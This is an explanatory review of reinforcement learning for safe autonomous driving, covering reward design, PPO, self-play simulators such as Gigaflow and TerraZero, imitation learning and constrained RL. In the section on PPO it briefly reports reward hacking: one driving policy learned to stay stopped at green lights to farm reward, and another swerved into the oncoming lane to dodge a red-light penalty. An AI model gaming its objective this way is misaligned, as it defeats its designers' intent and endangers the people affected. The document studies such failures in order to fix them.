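# Safety of reinforcement learning in autonomous driving: avoiding collisions, obeying traffic rules and driving among people

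## How a driving policy is trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score (the reward) and adjusts its behaviour to increase that score. In autonomous driving, engineers use RL to train the function that decides how a car steers, accelerates and brakes. Nearly all of this training takes place in simulation, because the program must cause some collisions to learn how they affect its reward.

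For most of the field's history, RL played a small part. *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, by Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, describes planning software for automated cars as traditionally either a set of hand-written rules or a network trained to copy human drivers. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a survey by Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), credits the first successful use of deep RL on a real car to a system that learned to follow a lane from a single camera. RL has since been used to train robotaxis and planners for whole cities, but it still has the same safety problem. Training treats a collision only as a low score to be weighed against every other score, and the method itself does not guarantee that the finished program avoids collisions or obeys the law.

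### The parts of a driving system

Engineers usually divide the driving task into four parts. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a description of the scene, including vehicles, people, lanes and traffic lights. Prediction estimates where other road users will go. Planning chooses a path and a speed for the ego vehicle (the car the program controls). Control converts that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The boundaries between these parts vary, and some "end-to-end" systems use one trained network to turn camera images into a planned path.

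Developers usually use RL to train planning, sometimes together with control, and use other methods for perception. This is mostly because RL needs an enormous amount of practice, and simulating realistic camera images for all of it is slow. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, shows the common way to avoid this problem. Xiaomi's engineers use RL to train a small network of 5.7 million parameters, which receives the positions of up to 96 road users, the map and the state of the traffic lights directly from the simulator. A second network then learns to reproduce the first one's paths from camera images alone. Because the first network has near-perfect information about the scene, a collision rate measured during the RL stage excludes collisions that happen because the cameras missed a pedestrian.

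### A car approaching a junction

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), 20 metres from a traffic light that has just turned red, and its route continues straight on. The *state* is the current situation, including the car's speed and position, the light and the other road users. An *action* is what the car does next. The *policy* is the trained function that maps what the car observes to a probability for each possible action. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a simulator built around a map of the Estonian city of Tartu. In this simulator, the policy picks a steering angle and one of seven accelerations, from −4 to +4 m/s², ten times a second.

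The *reward* is the number that the simulator returns after each step. Four terms from the Tartu reward function, at their highest weights, are enough for the junction:

- progress: +0.25 for reaching the next waypoint on the route
- collision with a vehicle: −(1 + 0.1v), where v is the ego vehicle's speed in m/s, so −2 at 10 m/s
- red light: −1 for crossing the stop line on red
- comfort: −0.01 for every step in which acceleration or braking exceeds 3 m/s²

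RL does not maximise the reward of the next step, which would make braking pointless. It maximises the *discounted return*, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99 per step and a waypoint 10 metres beyond the stop line, the choices at the junction compare as follows.

| What the car does | Rewards | Discounted return |
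|---|---|---|
| Brakes at once at 2.67 m/s², waits, reaches the waypoint after 12 s | +0.25 | +0.07 |
| Brakes half a second late at 4 m/s², waits, reaches the waypoint after 12 s | −0.01 on 25 steps, then +0.25 | −0.14 |
| Drives through on red, reaches the waypoint after 3 s | −1, then +0.25 | −0.63 |
| Drives through on red and hits a crossing car half a second later | −1, then −2 | −2.37 |

Early, gentle braking has the highest return, even though no one wrote a rule for it. This result depends on the weights. If the red-light penalty were 0.1 instead of 1, driving through an empty junction would return +0.10, which is more than waiting would. Sisask and colleagues draw the weights at random for each simulated vehicle so that the training traffic contains both reckless and careful drivers. When they test the policy, they set the weights to their maximum.

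The *value function* gives the return that the policy can expect, on average, from a given state onwards. For a policy that already brakes well, the value of the state at 20 metres is about +0.07. If the policy instead drives through on red, the outcome is about 0.7 worse than this value. Training uses this difference between outcome and expectation, called the *advantage*. In practice, a second neural network, the critic, learns to estimate the value function alongside the policy.

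Most of the driving systems described here learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In each round, the current policy drives for a fixed number of steps in many simulated worlds at once. PPO estimates the advantage of each action taken, then changes the network to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The updated policy then drives again to collect fresh data. PPO limits how much the policy changes in each round, because a batch of experience is only a sample and a policy that changes too much in response to one sample can collapse. For each action, PPO computes the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Raising this ratio above 1 + ε for an action with a positive advantage, or lowering it below 1 − ε for one with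 a negative advantage, does not increase the objective further. With the typical ε of 0.2, there is no gain from raising an action's probability from 10% to more than 12% in one round. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it, where 0 was the score of a random policy.

PPO trains a policy to increase the reward as written, which may not match what the designers intended. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, retrained an earlier RL driver called Roach, whose reward function rewarded the car at every step for driving at the correct speed, which is zero at a red light. Since lights in the simulator were red most of the time, some policies learned to stay stopped when the light turned green so they could collect the easy reward of the next red phase. In the Tartu experiment, the penalty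 for running a red light applied to crossing a line across the lane that enters the junction, and the policy sometimes went around the line by driving into the oncoming lane. This accounted for roughly 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. Most of the others occurred because the training and test simulators defined running a red light differently.

Jaeger and colleagues address the problem with a simpler reward. They reward only the percentage of the route completed, scale that reward down while the car breaks a soft rule such as the speed limit, and end the episode at a collision, so the car can earn nothing more. A car that waits at a green light therefore earns nothing, which closes one kind of loophole. The designer must still choose how heavily to weigh a collision relative to an unfinished journey.

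### Learning from people instead

The main alternative to RL is imitation learning, which uses demonstrations instead of rewards. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, explains that the human expert judges the behaviour in RL but demonstrates it in imitation learning. In the simplest form of imitation learning, engineers record human drivers and train a network to output the action the human took in each recorded state. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes imitation as the dominant approach in practice because it scales with the large stores of recorded driving that companies already own. Imitation learning also needs no reward function, and the network learns human habits that would be hard to write down.

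A small mistake can take an imitating policy into situations that its training recordings rarely cover. Recorded drivers nearly always brake in time for a red light, so the recordings hold few examples of a car 10 metres from the line and still at full speed. A policy that brakes slightly late arrives in that state, has little to copy, and is likely to err further. Researchers call the mismatch between recorded and encountered situations covariate shift, and the resulting build-up of mistakes compounding errors. A related weakness is causal confusion. A driver who is already slowing usually goes on slowing, so a network that receives the car's own motion as an input can learn to continue that motion and give too little weight to the light that caused it. *DriveMLP* cites the example of Diffusion Planner, an imitation-trained system that lost nearly 10 percentage points in simulated driving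 when it received more information about the state of its own car.

RL avoids the first problem because the policy practises in the states that its own mistakes lead to. However, *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) calls RL driving methods notoriously unstable to tune and notes that they often perform worse when moved from the simulator to the real world. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) compared the approaches at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, on more than 100,000 miles of driving recorded in San Francisco. On the most difficult scenes, a policy trained by both methods at once had over 38% fewer failures (collisions or departures from the road) than one trained by imitation alone. It beat the pure RL policy by a similar margin, and the pure RL policy also swerved more and accelerated abruptly. The comparison is limited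 because the other road users in these tests followed their recorded paths whatever the car did.

Combining imitation with RL has since become common. In June 2026, NVIDIA, which sells chips and software to carmakers, described a procedure in which a model first learns from recordings of human driving and then improves by RL on the consequences of its own actions. Other developers don't use imitation. Xiaomi, for example, starts its RL network from random parameters and uses human recordings only for the scenes and destinations it practises with.

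### Simulated traffic that responds

The easiest way to fill a simulator with traffic is to replay a recording. The ego vehicle can drive differently from the recorded car, but all other road users repeat their recorded movements. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a company post of August 2026, compares this to stepping into a video in which the traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions".

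Replay distorts both training and testing. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the recorded car behind may run into it. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) found that in four of their policy's 15 collisions on one benchmark built on recordings, a pedestrian who could not react had walked into the car while it stood still or was taking evasive action. Road users who enter late in a recording may also appear where the ego vehicle already is. The simulator in *DriveZero* therefore adds such a road user only if the ego vehicle is within 5 metres of its recorded position and points in nearly the recorded direction, and if the new road user would not collide with anyone.

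In closed-loop simulation, the ego vehicle's actions change what happens next, including how others respond, so the simulator needs a model of the other drivers. A simple one is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that makes each car keep a speed-dependent gap to the car in front. Another is a network trained on human driving. In self-play, copies of the policy under training drive the other vehicles. Xiaomi used the Intelligent Driver Model for most of its reported experiments but chose self-play for the version it put on real roads, reasoning that cars that replay recorded drives or follow fixed rules do not respond as real drivers do. Self-play improved benchmark results little, which Xiaomi attributes to the benchmark's use of the Intelligent Driver Model for its own traffic. With any of these models, the policy learns to be safe among the drivers in the simulator.

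### Waymo's training loop

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) is the fullest account from a company with driverless cars in regular service. It describes three components that share one large underlying model. The Driver produces the car's trajectory. The Simulator generates the surrounding traffic and the sensor data. The Critic evaluates the driving on criteria that include safety, compliance with traffic law, progress through a turn and braking comfort.

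These components form two loops. In the inner loop, the Driver acts in the Simulator, receives rewards or penalties for its actions, and improves by RL. In the outer loop, the Critic searches records of driverless trips for poor driving, and Waymo generates better alternatives and adds them to the training data. The Simulator and Critic then test the revised Driver before the company's safety process decides on its release. Waymo trains large versions of the three models and then transfers their behaviour to smaller ones, which are fast enough to run in a car. Since February 2026 Waymo has also had a simulator that produces both camera and lidar data for events its fleet may never have encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. It can also rerun a recorded trip to test whether the car could safely have proceeded where it yielded.

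In its account, Waymo does not describe the reward function or say how much of the Driver's behaviour comes from RL and how much from recorded driving. A separate validation layer in the car also checks the Driver's trajectories, so the Driver alone does not determine what the car does. The fleet's safety record therefore reflects the whole system and cannot be used to measure what RL achieved.

### Mixed traffic, and three views on safety

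All these cars have to work in mixed traffic, where automated vehicles share the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. This is hard partly because other people's goals are hidden. An oncoming car that slows down before a junction may be giving way, turning or looking for a house number, and Rahmani and colleagues point out that the ego vehicle can only infer which from motion, context and the traffic rules. The same observations can therefore be followed by different outcomes. Some simulators reproduce this uncertainty deliberately. In Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' simulator, vehicles observe their neighbours' positions and speeds but never their destinations or driving styles.

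People also react to the car. If the ego vehicle creeps forward at the junction, the oncoming driver may stop for it or may speed up to get past first, so the right action depends on how the driver will respond to it. A policy can get very good at this with one population of drivers and fail with another. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that planners trained in self-play for 100 billion steps had few collisions when driving among copies of themselves, but this did not carry over to traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. *SPACeR* (2025) raises a related concern that a policy which only maximises reward may behave in ways people cannot anticipate.

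Researchers hold three main views on how to make such a policy safe. Some think a policy will learn to avoid nearly every kind of crash if it drives far enough in simulation, among sufficiently varied traffic. Others think collisions should not be just another term in the reward, because progress can outweigh them. They would have training maximise reward while keeping a separate safety measure, such as the collision rate, below a limit. A third group thinks no training is enough by itself, and that a safety layer outside the policy must check each proposed action before the car executes it and replace the action if necessary.

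Which of these is right depends partly on how people drive, because each method makes assumptions about other road users. It also depends on whether anyone can write traffic law precisely enough for a reward function or a safety layer to use, and on what a car should do when every available action leads to a collision. The three camps rely on different evidence, including simulated kilometres, mathematical proofs and crash statistics, and they disagree about how much any of it shows about a car on a public road.

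## The case for learning safety from simulated driving

Most recorded driving consists of lane following, gentle curves and predictable stops. Close cut-ins, pedestrians stepping into the road and left turns across oncoming traffic matter far more for safety, but even a large fleet records few of them. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) argues that imitation learning therefore struggles with the situations that determine whether a car is ready for the road, and that collecting more recordings helps only slowly. A simulator can produce any number of these situations, and a policy can crash in them without hurting anyone.

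On this view, a policy can learn caution without anyone programming it. The policy loses reward whenever it collides, so if it meets enough drivers who cut in, brake without warning or run red lights, it will learn to keep its distance. Self-play helps because the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy, so training gets harder without anyone designing harder scenarios. Developers should therefore focus on making the simulator fast and its traffic varied. Apple's Gigaflow and Applied Intuition's TerraZero both test this idea at very large scale without human demonstrations.

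### Gigaflow

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built the Gigaflow simulator at Apple and published their results in February 2025. In each simulated world, the simulator places between one and 150 road users at random on a road map and gives each a destination and up to three waypoints. The eight base maps contain 136 km of lanes, and the simulator stretches, shears and mirrors them into 128 variants. Eight graphics processors (GPUs) run 38,400 simulated worlds at once. The scenarios are unscripted, and traffic jams and blocked junctions arise because many road users need to pass through the same place.

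A single neural network controls every road user, from pedestrians to lorries, and only its inputs differ. At the start of each episode, the simulator randomly assigns each road user a size, a responsiveness to throttle and steering, and a set of reward weights. The network receives these numbers along with its view of the road. A road user with the lowest collision weight loses 1 point for a crash at 10 m/s, as much as it earns by reaching a waypoint. One with the highest weight loses 4 points for the same crash. The weight for running a red light also varies, from 0 to 1, so some drivers receive no penalty for it. The network does not receive the weights of neighbouring road users, so the policy has to cope with reckless drivers it cannot identify in advance. After training, engineers can set the weights to cautious values without retraining the network, as Sisask and colleagues did in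 their Tartu simulator, which reproduces this method.

The simulator deliberately makes up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason. It leaves their experience out of the training data, so the policy learns to avoid such drivers without learning to imitate them. Traffic lights also vary at random, but no red phase lasts more than ten seconds, because discounting can make driving through a long red light more rewarding than waiting. At Gigaflow's discount factor of 0.999 per 0.3-second step, a reward loses about 3% of its value over ten seconds and 18% over a minute. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the trained policy still waits at the much longer red lights it sometimes meets in other simulators.

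Gigaflow trains the network with PPO and filters out samples that contribute little to learning. Much of the simulated driving is as uneventful as recorded driving. Once the critic can predict how an empty stretch of road will turn out, every action there has an advantage close to zero and barely changes the policy. The filter therefore discards any sample whose advantage has a magnitude below 1% of a running average of the largest magnitude. This removes about 80% of the samples and more than doubles the speed of training. It also produced a better driving policy, which surprised the researchers. In shorter training runs without the filter, the policy failed to reach up to 5% of its destinations in time.

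A full run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. The researchers estimate a cost of less than $5 per million km, which puts the full run at under $8,000.

Tests during training support the claim that scale matters. In one test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion steps, they avoided one another, but only those on the right got through. After 100 billion steps, or about 90 million km, all of them merged without incident. The cars needed the full trillion steps to master another test, in which three streams of traffic had to merge around road closures without traffic lights.

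Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested one policy, without further training, on three benchmarks built by other groups. Its training had used no real maps or recordings of human drivers. CARLA is a simulator of virtual towns with hand-designed hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax rebuild scenes of 8 to 14 seconds from recordings of real traffic. The policy scored 94.7 out of 100 on CARLA (averaged over three sets of routes), 93.8 on nuPlan and 99.2 on Waymax. The best earlier results, from systems designed or trained for each benchmark, were 88.3, 92.2 and 94.3.

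These scores are close to the limit of what the benchmarks can measure. In Waymax, the recorded human drivers register a collision in 0.61% of scenes, compared with 0.43% for the Gigaflow policy, which suggests errors in the recorded positions. The researchers attribute nearly all of their policy's own collisions to flaws in the benchmarks. The benchmarks also differ in how they define good driving. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, but nuPlan does not penalise running one, so a high nuPlan score is no evidence that a policy stops at red lights.

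### Three million kilometres between incidents

The most quoted result comes from Gigaflow's own simulator. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that cars there drove an average of over 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, before colliding or leaving the road. For comparison, they cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers across the United States, and up to one crash per 24,800 km in narrower settings such as San Francisco.

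These numbers do not show that the policy is safer than a human driver, because the test conditions were very different from a public road. Each world held 50 vehicles, all driven by copies of the same policy with the collision weight at its maximum, so there were no reckless drivers and every neighbour reacted as the policy would. The smallest vehicle was 2 metres long and 1.5 metres wide, so there were no pedestrians. The researchers also removed the random disturbances from the cars' motion, restored regular traffic lights and had the policy make decisions 15 times a second, up from about three during training. They made each vehicle appear 10 cm larger on every side, which gave the cars a margin for error. The policy knew the exact position and speed of the vehicles around it, and there was no rain, glare or mechanical failure.

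The figure also reflects how well the simulator worked. Collisions became so rare that software bugs came to cause most of them, and the team repeatedly trained new policies, watched videos of the crashes and fixed the faults it found. Many of the remaining cases in which cars left the road came from gaps between neighbouring lanes in the map files, some less than a millimetre wide.

Police reports leave out many minor bumps, while Gigaflow counts every contact. This favours the human drivers in the comparison, but it doesn't make up for the difference in traffic. In Waymax, the same policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 eight-second scenes, or about one every half hour. Even the five that the researchers considered avoidable and the policy's own fault amount to one every 20 hours. Waymax scenes include many merges and unprotected turns, so these aren't rates for ordinary driving either. But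 they show how much the collision rate depends on who else is on the road, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* found a similar dependence in other policies trained by self-play.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues present the figure partly as evidence that Gigaflow can simulate traffic for long periods without breaking down, and it is good evidence of that. As a safety figure, it measures how well the policy coordinates with careful copies of itself.

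### TerraZero

Gigaflow relies on random variation to produce rare situations. Wu and colleagues at the vehicle-software company Applied Intuition object that some situations will never arise this way. Gigaflow's worlds contain moving road users and stationary vehicles, but no roadworks, crash scenes or pedestrians crossing away from a crossing. TerraZero, released in July 2026, generates these on purpose.

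It starts with maps of real streets taken from recorded driving data, and discards the recorded traffic. On each map it places the vehicles that the policy controls and a random mixture of other road users and obstacles that follow rules:

- parked cars, buses and trucks, and debris on the road
- clusters of crashed vehicles, such as a rear-end chain or a side impact
- lanes closed by cones, sometimes with workers beside them
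- pedestrians on crossings, alone or in groups, and others who cross mid-block
- cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model, which can switch between cautious and assertive behaviour during an episode

The mix of road users changes with every episode, as do the vehicles' sizes, handling and reward weights, so a single map can provide an almost unlimited number of scenes. The scripted road users also make copies of the policy less likely to learn to drive in ways that work only with each other.

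TerraZero's policy is a small network with about 3.5 million parameters. It learns by PPO from random parameters, without human demonstrations, using a reward modelled on Gigaflow's. It also drives without a fallback planner, whereas many of the leading systems on these benchmarks combine a trained network with hand-written rules that propose or select the final path. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, simulates a set of candidate paths and picks the one with the best score for progress, comfort and distance from a collision.

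Wu and colleagues tested the policy on two benchmarks. Val14 is a standard set of common urban scenes from nuPlan. InterPlan modifies nuPlan scenes to include roadworks, accident sites, jaywalkers and difficult lane changes. They compared the policy's scores with published results for other planners.

| Planner | Method | val14 | InterPlan (80 scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraZero | RL in self-play | 94.19 | 70.87 |
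| Gigaflow | RL in self-play | 93.8 | – |
| SPDM, 15 candidate paths | rules | 92.28 | 42.00 |
| SPDM, 60 candidate paths | rules | 91.60 | 63.66 |
| FlowDrive | imitation | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| FlowDrive with rule-based selection | imitation and rules | 92.96 | 44.05 |

TerraZero's lead on val14 is small. Its lead on InterPlan is more informative, because planners that do well in ordinary traffic usually do much worse on InterPlan. SPDM, an extension of PDM-Closed, needs 60 candidate paths to do well on InterPlan, and with that many it scores lower on val14. TerraZero leads on both benchmarks with the same trained network, although Wu and colleagues adjust the policy's reward weights for each one.

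However, the policy had practised similar scenes. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to training on cones, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers, which InterPlan also tests. This is good evidence that a policy can learn to handle a kind of hazard that engineers have put in the simulator, but weaker evidence about hazards that nobody thought to include. Rare scenes also remained more dangerous than ordinary ones. On a larger InterPlan set of 335 scenes, the policy scored 95.5 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, compared with 99.02 on val14. It had more trouble making progress, scoring 67.1.

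Another experiment suggests that variety in the traffic matters more than the number of maps. Wu and colleagues trained separate policies on different sets of maps and tested each on places it had not seen. A policy trained on only five synthetic CARLA towns scored 0.720 for resemblance to human driving, while the best policy, trained on maps from hundreds of thousands of recorded scenes, scored 0.731. In Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left, unlike in the US, a policy trained only on US cities did as well as one whose training had included Singapore. These results support the case for randomisation and weaken one of Wu and colleagues' criticisms of Gigaflow, that it trained on synthetic maps.

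### From the simulator to the road

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked only in simulation, and they write that such policies must be transferred to real vehicles before anyone can make claims about how well they work there. Wu and colleagues list this transfer as future work.

Part of the difficulty is physical, because a simulator only approximates how a real car's tyres, its load and the road surface affect how quickly it stops. Engineers usually address this with domain randomisation, varying the simulator's physics during training so that the real car will fall somewhere within the range. Gigaflow, for example, multiplies each vehicle's response to throttle and steering by random factors between 0.8 and 1.25. TerraZero randomises its vehicles in a similar way, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem of tyre friction, suspension and air resistance.

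In both projects, the policy receives the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users directly from the simulator, so perception remains a separate problem. Gigaflow adds some noise and limits each vehicle to observing its 20 nearest neighbours during training, but it does not model objects that block the view. A pedestrian behind a parked van is therefore as visible as one in the open, and training does little to teach the policy to slow down for a van that might be hiding someone.

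Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, extend self-play to policies that drive from images. Their simulator, Gigapixel, draws what a car's camera would see in a much simplified world, where vehicles and pedestrians are boxes, lane markings are thin strips and traffic lights are small spheres. Training has three stages:

1. A small network, the teacher, learns by RL in self-play. Like Gigaflow's policy, it receives exact positions from the simulator.
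2. A larger network, the student, controls all the vehicles using only the simplified images. Wherever the student ends up, the teacher drives on from there in a parallel copy of the simulation, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's path.
3. The researchers pair real camera images with simplified drawings of the same scenes. They adjust the part of the student that processes images until it responds to both in the same way, and leave the part that plans the path unchanged.

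The first two stages are separate because RL directly from images is extremely slow. In a test with a simple network, a student learning from the teacher reached a given score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than RL from images. The student also avoids the main weakness of ordinary imitation, because the teacher shows it how to recover from the mistakes it makes.

Rowe and colleagues tested their self-play policy in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator reconstructed from real scenes. It had an average driving score of 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained to imitate human drivers. With a simpler version of the network the gain was larger, from 20.7 to 33.2. On the hardest scenes, where other vehicles try to cause a collision, the imitation policy scored higher, 32.5 to 21.6. They found that the imitation policy tended to drive fast and so escaped some of these vehicles, while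 the self-play policy gave way and got stuck. The imitation policy's average speed at collision was 5.27 m/s, compared with 1.95 m/s for the self-play policy.

These results show that some of the caution learned in a crude simulated world carries over to realistic images. Driving from images is still much harder. The self-play policy completed only about half of each route on average, whereas policies given exact positions score above 90 on nuPlan, although the two benchmarks measure different things. Rowe and colleagues note that their simplified world cannot represent debris, unusual obstacles, weather or lighting. The teacher can also react to a pedestrian whom the student cannot yet see, and in that case the student cannot learn when to brake.

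### Adding reinforcement learning to imitation

Rowe and colleagues expect the most capable real-world policies to combine self-play with human data, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest the same. The 2022 Waymo method of Lu and colleagues combines RL with human data by maximising the sum of two quantities:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] + λ · E[log π(a | s)]

The first quantity is the expected discounted return from the policy's own driving in simulation. The second increases with the probability that the policy π assigns to the action a that a human driver took in the recorded state s. The number λ sets the weight given to imitation. Both quantities guide the policy in states that the recordings cover well, but the policy has to rely mainly on the reward in states they do not cover.

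Imitation already teaches the policy to drive normally, so the reward needs only two terms, a penalty for coming within a metre of another vehicle and a penalty for coming within a metre of the road's edge or crossing it. Lu and colleagues trained each kind of policy on the hardest tenth of their scenes, as rated by a model that predicts collisions and near misses.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered relative to the human driver |
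|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation practised in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and RL together | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combined method clearly beat even the stronger form of imitation, but across all scenes it did slightly worse. This fits the argument that RL helps most where recordings are scarce. The combined policy covered about a tenth less distance than either imitation policy, so some of its safety may come from driving more slowly. But the test may also have understated the policy's benefit, because in 15 of 40 sampled failures, a replayed vehicle ran into it because the vehicle could not react.

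NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) applies the same combination to a much larger model. This vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and produces a path for the next six seconds. NVIDIA first trains a general model of images and text to output paths, then trains it on recorded driving with written explanations, and finally uses RL. The RL reward combines a large reasoning model's grade for the explanation with measures of how good the path is and whether it matches the explanation.

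In closed-loop simulation, the finished model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that produced only paths. Because this compares two complete systems, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from RL. For the RL stage alone, NVIDIA reports that the quality of the explanations rose by 45% and their consistency with the car's actions by 37%, but neither is a measure of collisions. Consistency could still matter for safety, since NVIDIA suggests using the explanations to monitor the car as it drives, which works only if they match what the car does. The model has also driven a real car on city streets, taking 99 milliseconds per decision.

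*VLADriveBench* (2026) describes a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, as having the same design, with RL fine-tuning also used to align its explanations with its actions. The benchmark checks for such a link by replacing the model's explanation with different text and seeing whether the path changes.

Refining an imitation policy with RL has not always worked as well as training from scratch. PlannerRFT, a planner refined this way, scored 84.46 in the val14 results that Wu and colleagues collected, almost ten points below TerraZero, which was trained from scratch. But val14 gives the planner exact positions and mostly tests ordinary urban driving, so the comparison may not hold for a system like Alpamayo that works from cameras.

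Designers who add imitation to RL still have to choose weights. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress made their policy cover much more ground with little loss of safety, while a large one made it perform worse. They also had to set the balance between imitation and RL by hand. As a next step, they proposed making safety an explicit constraint.

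## The case for making safety a constraint in training

When collisions are only one term in the reward, the reward for progress can outweigh the collision penalty. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argued in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that increasing the penalty fails to fix this when accidents are rare.

### Why a larger penalty is not enough

Their example is overtaking. Suppose a completed overtake earns 1 point and an abandoned one nothing. A cautious policy completes 90% of its overtakes and never crashes, while a reckless one completes nearly all of them and crashes once in a million attempts. If the penalty for a crash is 1,000 points, crashes lower the reckless policy's average score by only 0.001, while the extra overtakes raise it by 0.1. Training therefore favors the reckless policy. The cautious policy scores higher only if the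 penalty exceeds 100,000 points.

An accident with probability p and penalty r lowers the expected return by p × r. If ordinary returns lie between −1 and 1, r must be roughly 1/p to matter, which here means about a million points.

A penalty of that size makes the return very hard to estimate. The variance of the return R, its average squared distance from the mean, is approximately

Var[R] ≈ p · r²

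If p is one in a million and r is one million, the variance of the return is about one million, compared with at most 1 without accidents. Estimating the average return with a standard error of 0.1 would then take about 100 million attempts, instead of 100 or fewer. If r equals 1/p, the variance is also about 1/p, so the estimate takes more attempts as accidents get rarer.

Learning is harder still, because it requires working out which actions changed the return. On average, only one attempt in a million would end in a crash, so most batches of experience would contain no accident, and in those batches reckless driving would seem beneficial. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that subtracting a baseline from the return, a standard way to reduce variance, does not solve this problem, because estimating the baseline is just as difficult.

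Simulated attempts have become much cheaper since 2016. Gigaflow trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, equal to 320 million trips of 5 km. At one accident per million trips, that would still include about 320 accidents, and Gigaflow's filter discards most of the uneventful experience around them. Crashes also have warning signs. Half a second before impact, the chance of a crash may be 50% instead of one in a million, and a critic that recognises such states can help train the policy to avoid them. Gigaflow's trained policy rarely crashes, even though its largest penalty for a crash at 10 m/s was 4 points. This suggests that safety and progress conflict less often than the overtaking example implies.

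However, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give one in a billion as an example of a suitably low accident probability. At that rate, the same training run would include 0.3 accidents on average, so a filter would most likely have no crashes to select.

### Separating costs from rewards

Constrained training starts from a different problem with penalties, which is that somebody has to choose their size. It uses a model called a *constrained Markov decision process*. This has the same states, actions and rewards as ordinary RL, with the addition of a cost function c and a limit d. The aim is to find the policy π that solves

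maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]
subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

The first expression is the expected return, J_R(π), and the second is the expected cost, J_C(π). Suppose that a collision has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, each trip ends at its first collision, and there is no discounting. J_C is then the share of trips that end in a collision, and a limit of d = 0.001 allows at most one such trip in a thousand. People who know nothing about the reward function can discuss whether that limit is acceptable, but they could hardly do the same for a penalty of 100,000 points. Designers can also set separate limits for different costs, such as collisions and red-light violations.

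The most common way to solve the problem is to combine the two quantities in a *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the current price of a unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps. It first changes the policy to increase L, and then updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (J_C(π) − d))

The penalty weight λ rises while the policy's average cost exceeds the limit and falls when it is below, at a rate set by the step size α. *BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigns a cost of 50 to a collision with a given road user and sets the limit at 0.1, with α at 0.035 and an initial λ of 0.001. If 3% of trips end in such a collision, the average cost is 1.5, and the update raises λ by 0.035 × 1.4, to about 0.05. The penalty for a collision is then 50 × 0.05, or 2.5 points. If the collision rate stays the same for another 20 rounds, the penalty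 rises to about 50 points.

The policy therefore still trains with a penalty in each round. The Lagrangian method automates the search for the penalty's size but does not remove the variance problem. To make the overtaking policy cautious, λ would have to rise above 100,000. The estimate of J_C also depends on seeing some accidents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* that constrained methods often fail to eliminate violations because the cost signal fades as violations become rare.

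Researchers therefore often attach costs to near misses as well. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), coming within a set distance incurs a cost, and coming within a smaller distance counts as a collision and ends the episode. Lian and colleagues add a cost that grows as the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, and they multiply it by the change in speed that the impact would cause in the ego vehicle. Such costs give the policy something to learn from on almost every trip, but a limit on them is harder to interpret than a limit on collisions. Lian and colleagues set near-miss limits of 100, 20 and 20 units for three road users, and none of these translates directly into a collision rate.

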